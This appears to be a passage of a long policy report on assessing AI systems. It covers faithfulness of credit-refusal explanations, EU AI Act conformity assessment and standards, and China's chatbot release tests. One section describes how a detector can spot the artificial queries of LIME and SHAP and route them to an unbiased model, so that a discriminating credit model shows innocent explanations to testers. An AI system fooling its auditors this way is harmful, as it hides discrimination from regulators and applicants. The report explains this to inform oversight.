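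|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $30,000 | 30% | 10 | 15 |
| Applicants who just passed | $35,000 | 35% | 20 | 10 |

Suppose a lender refuses someone whose main problem is debt when compared with all applicants, but income when compared with those who just passed. The CFPB's commentary accepts both comparisons, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. Two lenders using the same model could therefore give this person different main reasons for refusal, and both would comply.

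*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes a good case for comparing applicants with people who narrowly passed, because a refused applicant wants to know where they fell short of approval. The paper examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give applicants. The procedure allows this comparison, but the researchers' example compares applicants with a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

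### Methods disagree, and so do the tests of them

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to the same models, including one trained on German loan data, and found that the methods often disagreed about which facts mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such disagreements at work, and many settled them with rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method.

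Researchers have many tests for which explanation is most accurate, but the tests can disagree too. Suppose a model rejects anyone with either a bankruptcy or three missed payments, and an applicant has both. The rejection notice gives only the bankruptcy as the reason. One test keeps the bankruptcy and changes everything else to favourable values. The model still rejects the applicant, so the explanation passes. Another test removes the bankruptcy and keeps everything else. The model still rejects the applicant because of the missed payments, so the explanation fails.

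Shanklin and colleagues compare eight such measures and prove that three widely used ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They do not measure how often this happens with real loan applications. More importantly, they point out that better measurement will not remove the disagreement, because the measures check different claims. "This reason was enough for a refusal" and "without this reason you would have been approved" are both claims about the model, and one can be true while the other is false. A standard that only requires an explanation to be "accurate" leaves the company free to choose the measure.

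### A biased model with innocent explanations

A company could also deliberately deceive the tester. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to fool two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, the second of which is based on Shapley values. Both methods work by running the model on altered versions of a real case. Many of these versions combine features that rarely occur together, such as a young applicant with a forty-year credit history.

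Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the artificial cases, then used it to send real applicants to a model that discriminated and artificial ones to a model that did not. In their experiment with the German loan data, the discriminating model decided by sex, but the explanations could be made to point to an innocent factor instead.

This requires deliberate fraud, and an assessor who can inspect the code or compare decisions on real applications has a good chance of finding it. An assessor who can only query the system and read the explanations has a much weaker check. Honest companies can also choose a convenient explanation, since they select the method and the baseline. An applicant who sees only the result cannot tell whether another choice would have given a different reason.

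### An accurate reason can be poor advice

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the Shapley calculation is correct but the notice is of little use. In simplified form, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications and omits the combination that added the most.

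But correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, which would be enough for approval if the applicant was 3.5 points over the limit. Correcting either of the named problems alone would not be enough. If the credit-use figure was a mistake in the file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would solve the problem here, but not for a model with dozens of interacting facts.

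Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a flaw. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would mention neither.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies language models that explain why a computer system denied someone access. It scores the explanations separately for truth and usefulness. A judging model rates whether the stated reasons are true, and whether the request would be allowed if the person changed exactly the facts named. A credit standard could use the second question as a test, provided it excluded changes nobody can make, such as becoming older.

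People also have to understand the explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presented legal experts with several explanations of a credit refusal, including charts of Shapley values. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. Ordinary applicants would probably find the same charts at least as difficult.

Even a clear and accurate explanation does not show that the refusal was right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, reports that German researchers have proved this mathematically for the most popular methods. In the income and debt example above, debt contributes −0.225 whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan.

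### Readable models or outcome tests?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that approximates a complex model must sometimes be wrong about it. If it were always right, the lender could use it in place of the model. She also argued that readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones for well-organised data such as credit records. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

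An assessor could enforce this rule by comparing both models on the same past loans, although somebody would have to decide how small a difference counts as "equally well". The rule would make manipulation much harder and let the assessor check every calculation. It would not settle which reason to give, because that problem arose in the baseline example even though the scorecard was readable.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) studies lenders' use of a readable model for some applicants and a machine-learning model for the rest. Overall approval rates in such a system can look fair even if it sends a disproportionate share of a protected group to the model with the weaker explanations, so an assessor would also need to check which applicants are assigned to each model.

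Others think regulators should worry less about explanations and instead test lending outcomes. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argued in 2021 that inspecting a model's inputs is a poor way to find discrimination in lending, because other data can stand in for a characteristic the lender has removed. Comparing outcomes across groups can reveal discrimination even when every notice a lender sends gives an innocent reason.

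Outcome tests are better at finding such patterns, but they cannot show whether an individual's file contains a mistake. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, about 5% of consumers had errors in a credit report serious enough to risk worse loan terms. Testers may also have to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, because American lenders generally cannot ask for it, except for certain products such as mortgages.

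Federal credit rules have also moved away from outcome tests. In April 2026 the CFPB took the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unintended disparate impact. Its rule took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and accurate reasons for credit decisions matter more under this rule because they are one of the few ways an applicant might discover it.

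### What the standards specify

The main international document on explaining AI systems is ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025. It is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is not ready for a full standard. It describes methods of explanation and gives guidance on which ones suit the aims of developers, users, regulators and others at each stage of a system's life. It does not set a minimum for how accurate an explanation must be or what share of readers must understand it.

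NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) requires explanations to be meaningful to their audience and to reflect correctly how the system reached its output, but sets no thresholds for either requirement. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is easier to assess against because it defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, including users and accident investigators. The levels mostly depend on what information is available to each audience, so a system could reach a high level without proof that its explanations are accurate.

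American bank supervisors have not filled this gap. In April 2026 they replaced their guidance on managing model risk with a version that contains no enforceable standards. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

None of these documents has a measurable pass mark for the accuracy of an explanation. A standard could set one for a narrow purpose, for example by requiring that, in at least 99% of refusals, changing the facts named in the notice to values typical of people who narrowly passed would lead to approval. A random sample of 299 refusals with no failures would support that claim at 95% confidence. This would certify that the notices give workable advice, but checking that they include every principal reason, which American law also requires, would need a separate test.

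### Who answers for a wrong explanation

In the United States, the lender is responsible to the applicant for the reasons in its notice. Under the CFPB commentary, it cannot meet its duty to give specific reasons for a refusal just by passing on the credit bureau's list of factors that lowered the applicant's score. If another company delivers the notice, the lender is liable for that company's mistakes unless it gave the company accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent violations.

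An applicant can sue for actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, or more in a class action. The rules excuse accidental clerical and computer errors if the lender had reasonable safeguards, but not errors of legal judgement. A lender that follows the official commentary in good faith also has a defence, which makes the commentary's two comparison methods the closest American equivalent to the EU's presumption of conformity. It is harder for the applicant to show that the stated reasons were wrong, which will usually require access to the model through a lawsuit.

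A credit bureau has separate duties to follow reasonable procedures for keeping its reports accurate and to investigate entries that consumers dispute. A firm that only sells scoring software to a lender often has no direct duty to explain anything to the applicant, but the lender may be able to recover its losses from that firm under their contract.

EU law applies more directly to the scoring company. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, although it was the mobile operator that had refused her a contract. A company that breaches this right can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can also claim compensation if they prove that the breach harmed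 them.

The lender also has duties under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated means to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask it for a clear explanation and a human review. If the scoring company gives a false account and the lender repeats it, the applicant may therefore have claims against both.

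## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers to show that high-risk AI systems meet a list of requirements before they go on sale, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, much as older EU laws do for toys and lifts. For hiring tools, credit scoring and most other stand-alone systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so the result is a supplier's declaration of conformity, not a certificate. These duties start to apply in December 2027. For credit scoring, they add to a refused applicant's existing right to ask how a company calculated their score.

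### Which systems count as high-risk

Only "high-risk" systems need conformity assessment. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Diagnostic software like IDx-DR would usually qualify, because EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess most such software. Article 6(2) adds the uses listed in Annex III, which fall under these areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

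A provider can decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task such as sorting CVs by language. The provider must register the system and write down its reasons, which an authority can ask to see. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception doesn't cover software that ranks job applicants.

The EU amended these rules in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The amendment also moved machinery into the group of products, which includes cars and aircraft, where the AI requirements are applied through each sector's own rules. Because aircraft are in this group, EASA is writing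 its own proposal for aviation.

### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Find, test for and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct harmful bias |
| 11 | Write technical documentation that lets an authority assess the system |
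| 12 | Make the system log events automatically |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions, including the system's accuracy and known limits |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" accuracy. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the measure used, but a hiring tool does not automatically fail because it wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants or has an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. In the second case, the provider would still have to examine the gap and address any bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, but sets no test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

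Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and immigration authorities where it would be disproportionate, so the safeguard may be missing in the cases where a false match does the most harm.

### The routes in Article 43

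Article 43 determines who checks the system against these requirements.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including hiring and credit | The provider |
| Biometric system, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system without them, or with only some applied | A notified body |
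| Product under the main Annex I laws, such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires |

Under the procedure called internal control, the provider assesses its own AI system, and no outsider has to repeat a test or read the technical documentation before the sale. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which covers matters such as data handling, testing and staff responsibilities. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the AI system after sale match the documentation.

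For a hiring tool, the EU conformity assessment is broader than New York's bias audit, but New York requires an independent auditor and published figures. In the EU, the provider registers the system in a database and keeps the technical file for authorities, so an applicant will not normally see the test results.

The Act's drafters said they relied on providers to assess their own systems because professional certifiers had experience of product safety but little of systems that affect people through decisions about jobs or loans. The Commission can later extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses. Errors in hiring and credit decisions can do considerable harm, so the success of self-assessment depends on how well the EU's authorities use their powers after systems are sold.

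A notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can access the training and test data where it needs them. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can ask for access to the model only after other reasonable means have failed. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years and can be renewed after another assessment.

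The biometric category covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive characteristics, but not one-to-one verification. When police or immigration authorities will use a system that needs third-party assessment, the market surveillance authority (the regulator for products already on sale) assesses it instead of a notified body.

### How many notified bodies are there?

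Member states have probably designated few notified bodies under the AI Act, though the number is unclear. Authorities must describe each body's competence using a list of codes for types of AI, and the EU added that list only in July 2026. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some states are behind in appointing the authorities that make designations.

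Under the Omnibus, a body that already assesses products such as medical devices under EU product laws may temporarily assess the AI in them if its existing designation included checks of its independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This arrangement does not cover biometric systems outside those product laws, which will need newly designated bodies.

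### The declaration, the CE mark and later changes

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. The provider then attaches the CE mark, which can be digital for software, and includes the notified body's number if one took part. On a credit-scoring tool, the mark therefore means that the provider has taken responsibility for the tool's compliance, not that a government has approved it or that an independent body has tested its accuracy.

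A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and these do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, except that no regulator approves the plan for most Annex III systems.

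If the maker of a hiring tool planned monthly retraining on new applications and set limits for the acceptable change in error rates, an update within those limits would need no new assessment. Using the tool to choose employees for dismissal would change its purpose and require a new assessment. A customer that made such a change would become the provider, with all the provider's duties.

### What a harmonised standard adds

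The Act's requirements for "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data are hard to assess without more detail, which harmonised standards are supposed to supply. CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission reviews each one before publishing its reference in the Official Journal. A system that meets a published standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

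Suppose an authority suspects that a hiring tool's training data include too few older applicants. If the provider used a published standard on data quality, it can show that it followed each clause, and the authority then has to establish that the system breaks the Act anyway. Without such a standard, the provider has to persuade the authority that the data are representative enough.

According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, using a standard is voluntary, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. For example, following a standard on logging does not create a presumption that a system meets the accuracy requirements.

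The Commission requested standards in ten areas, from risk management and data to accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). When that document was last updated, in October 2026, one standard had been published and the rest were still in development.

### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

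The first standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation.

EN 18286 sets requirements for the provider's organisation. The published draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers management responsibility, staff competence, data management, validation, suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An assessor can ask whether a company has a procedure for validating its models and follows it. The standard does not set the error rate at which the company must reject a model.

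This follows from the law, since Article 17 imposes a duty on the company, but the only presumption of conformity available so far therefore covers the company's procedures. That presumption does not let biometric providers use self-assessment, because for that they need standards covering the requirements on the system itself.

Assessment against ISO/IEC 42001 also covers the organisation, and the standard sets no error rate. The European Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because it found "foundational differences" in the understanding of risk and in the purpose of the management system. The Commission gave this explanation in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

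ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A lender could therefore manage the risk of losing money on bad loans well under ISO/IEC 42001 while paying less attention to applicants it wrongly refuses. The standard also covers effects on people, so it overlaps with the Act, and much of the paperwork will be useful for both. However, a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

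### What the drafts contain

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (May 2026) is the most relevant draft available in detail. It requires a provider to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must have "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft does not specify acceptable levels.

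One hiring company could accept wrongly rejecting 5% of suitable applicants, and another could accept 10%. Both might follow the standard if they set and justified their limits through the required process. An authority could still argue that 10% is too high under the Act, but the standard would not specify a maximum rate.

Accuracy and bias have separate drafts. The accuracy draft also covers robustness and belongs to a "trustworthiness framework" whose first part deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. The bias draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Both drafts will probably specify how providers should select and report measures but leave most limits to the provider or to sector standards, because the Act sets none. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was the level of detail in the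 technical requirements.

A general standard can reasonably leave limits on error rates to sector standards. But if neither those standards nor regulators set a limit, the company selling the system will choose one and then assess whether its own product meets it.

### The postponement

The missing standards were the main reason for delaying the Act. Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports.

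| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council also blamed late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. Companies would otherwise have had to comply before they knew what evidence regulators would accept, and in some countries before there was a regulator.

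The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to the Official Journal. If the risk management standard takes as long, it will arrive around May 2027, about seven months before the first deadline. Companies can start work from the drafts, but a late change to them could be expensive.

The delay also lets more systems avoid assessment. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, unless the design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without being assessed. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares companies from assessing old products, but it also discourages improvements large enough to end it.

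### An emotion recognition system assessed by its developers

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried a self-assessment on a system that recognises facial expressions. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to detect the viewer's apparent emotion and changes the film in response. The original software was no longer in development, so they rebuilt it and then improved it.

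The software had to classify faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. The assessors used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six areas, of which they assessed reliability and fairness. They left out other areas with a similar level of risk because they lacked time.

| | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
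| Reported confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (a measure of uncertainty) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so they do not measure the improvement exactly. The confidence figures showed that the first version spread its confidence almost evenly across the four emotions, even though it was right more than half the time. Its entropy was close to ln(4), or 1.39, the value for a model that gives each emotion 25%. The original documentation had missed this. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the first version was not dependable and that an assessor who reads only the documentation can overlook such problems.

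Higher confidence is not always better. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all predictions, the improved model is overconfident, since it was right only 68.2% of the time. It would be more useful to require that confidence match accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

The improved model passed the assessment for both areas. Its accuracy was above the 60% minimum, which the AI Act does not set. Accuracy was 69.8% for women and 66.2% for men. It was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African American people. Autischer and colleagues considered the largest gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 45.6%. The researchers accepted this because the installation was not mainly for older people and because they could not find more training images, but they wrote that the problem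 would have to be solved before the model was put to other uses.

That decision may be reasonable for an art installation. It also shows how much freedom an assessor has when the standard sets no limit. The developers judged which gaps mattered, and a company with a product to sell would have a stronger reason to find the gaps acceptable.

Autischer and colleagues state that passing the catalogue does not establish compliance with the AI Act. Harmonised standards for the system were missing, and the catalogue is not one. It is also not the legal procedure, which further requires a quality management system, full technical documentation and monitoring after sale. Emotion recognition belongs to the biometric category, so a commercial provider would have to use a notified body without the relevant standards or common specifications. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in education,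 except for medical or safety reasons.

The exercise was still useful to the developers because it required them to collect information on sex, race and age that the original data lacked, and to test conditions such as poor light and head coverings. This is perhaps the best reason for a company to start an assessment before the law requires one.

### Should private bodies write these standards?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their standards influence how authorities apply a law on fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that large companies dominate CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, and that the public cannot see whom its experts represent or read its minutes.

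In James Elliott Construction (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to these standards. But the Court did not decide whether the public may also see the minutes and the list of participants, as European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho observed in a letter published in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

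The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission does not know which companies the experts work for, because the committee's platform shows only the national standards body that appointed them. The committee's code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who said what.

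There is a reasonable case for relying on this system. The EU has put technical detail into standards since 1985, because legislators cannot easily write or update test methods. People who build AI know which tests are practical, and companies are more likely to follow rules they understand. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the committee. Anyone can comment on drafts during the public enquiry, and member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited.

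Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses take part alongside industry, partly with EU money, and a small-business organisation chairs the group that works on risk and quality management. The Commission cites a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. However, "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and outsiders cannot check whether they do, which weakens this evidence.

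The need to finish the standards quickly has added to the problem. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. The enquiry remains open to everyone, but an objection about rights could then have no effect on the first version companies use.

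The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, since the Commission monitors the work and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, a suggestion it does not have to follow. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

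Engineers' expertise is a good reason to let them decide how to measure a false positive rate, but not how much higher the rate may be for one ethnic group than another. The draft on risk management leaves acceptable levels to the provider, which makes the decision less public. The Commission could set limits itself through "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

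### Duties after the CE mark

The provider must collect and analyse information about the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2027.

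The deployer, such as an employer or bank, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the deployer suspects a risk to health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authority. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Public bodies, and most lenders that use AI credit scores, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

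These duties depend on the deployer noticing a problem, but banks and employers do not find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid the loan or done the job well. Unless the provider plans a way to study such cases, its monitoring will miss many of the errors that matter most to applicants.

Market surveillance authorities are the main outside check on self-assessed systems. They can demand the technical documentation and the data, as well as the source code if other checks have failed. They can also challenge a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. For certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office does this work instead.

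If a system does not comply with the Act, the authority can order the provider to fix or withdraw it. Providers, deployers and notified bodies that neglect their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The authority can also order the withdrawal of a system that complies with the Act and carries the CE mark if it still endangers people. Fines go to the state, and an injured person has to seek compensation under separate liability rules.

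## Language models: China's release tests and Western approval proposals

China sets pass marks for chatbots, while the EU's AI Act sets no maximum error rate for any system. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, it must register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. This is a form of premarket authorisation, although the company does much of the testing. Neither the EU nor the United States has an equivalent test for language models, though three American bills would create some kind of federal check.

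### China's question banks

China's registration rules took effect in August 2023. The national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, supplied the tests in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Two government standards bodies issued its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it is meant to support registration, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to register.

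The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, sex, age, occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy | 20 |
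| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical or financial answers | 20 |

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 at random and puts them to the model. People judge the answers by hand, and software separately judges the answers to a sample at least as large. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's own output, before any filter, so the public service may be somewhat safer than the tested model.

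Two further tests measure refusals, each using a sample of at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions that call for a refusal and no more than 5% of those that do not. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse every political question. These two thresholds appear only in an appendix of reference methods, whereas the 90% threshold is in the main text.

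The provider can run all of these tests in-house. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that CAC staff were also putting batches of questions to companies' models as part of the review. CAC reported that it had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Apps that simply call a registered model need only a simpler filing with a local office, and CAC counts them separately.

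Companies that have to pass the tests helped to write them. The standard lists its drafting organisations, which include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The European Commission, by contrast, cannot say who is on the committee writing Europe's AI standards.

### What a 90% mark proves

Suppose a model gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions. It passes with 100 failures. The standard error of the measured rate is

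√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about 88.1% to 91.9%. The true rate could therefore be a little below the mark. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would reach 900 in about 17% of samples, and a model at 91% would miss it in about 12%. The test method sets no limit on how often a provider may draw a new sample. In five independent attempts, the 89% model would pass the check at least once about 60% of the time.

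The averaging matters more than this imprecision, because a mildly sexist joke and usable advice on a terrorist attack each count as one failure. If the bank of 2,000 contains the minimum of 50 questions on terrorism, about 25 of them will be in the sample. A model that answered all of them unacceptably would lose about 2.5 percentage points. A model that failed every question on three risks of this size, and no others, would still score about 92.5%.

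The refusal test does not close this gap. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on one risk, about 12 of those will appear in a sample of 300, and the model can answer up to 15 questions it should refuse and still pass. A model that refused every question it should except those about that risk would pass about 95% of the time.

Even a model that passes every sampled question on one risk may still fail often on that risk. If it handles all 25 terrorism questions acceptably, the exact version of the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about 11%. For a risk with 10 questions in the sample, the limit is 26%. A severe failure that occurs in one answer in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, but a service that answers ten million questions a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily.

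The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a 10% failure rate does not mean that 10% of everyday answers are bad. The test is also a reasonable way to find a model that often produces prohibited content, which seems to be the regulator's main concern. But the list has no separate category for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or for a model that escapes its operator's control. A regulator worried about those severe risks would need a separate pass mark for each, based on far more questions.

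### The EU's code of practice

Under the AI Act, a provider can release a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, without the conformity assessment and CE mark required for high-risk systems. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

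By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these duties. Instead, providers can sign a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. They can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but it carries no presumption of conformity. Signing still has a practical advantage, because the Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to justify its own approach.

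The code's chapter on safety covers the risks missing from China's list. Signatories must assess whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable serious cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control. The code sets no pass marks, and signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk. When they release a model, they send the Commission's AI Office a report on it. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

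China therefore has numerical thresholds for offensive and illegal speech, while the EU lists catastrophic risks without setting thresholds for them. One technical reason is that assessors can count insults in a model's output but can't measure the risk of a pandemic by causing one. They have to rely on substitutes, such as how well a model answers laboratory questions, and experts still disagree about what score on such a test would be dangerous.

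### The American bills

No US federal law requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a language model. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary review before release. In August, a group of senators argued that a rigorous process needs a statute (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026, on Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's website). On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord on safety with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Republican senators meanwhile blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

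The voluntary system has become more demanding since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. California's SB 53 already requires these companies to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but not to seek approval. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that how California carries out the law will affect policy well beyond the state.

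Three proposals were pending before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
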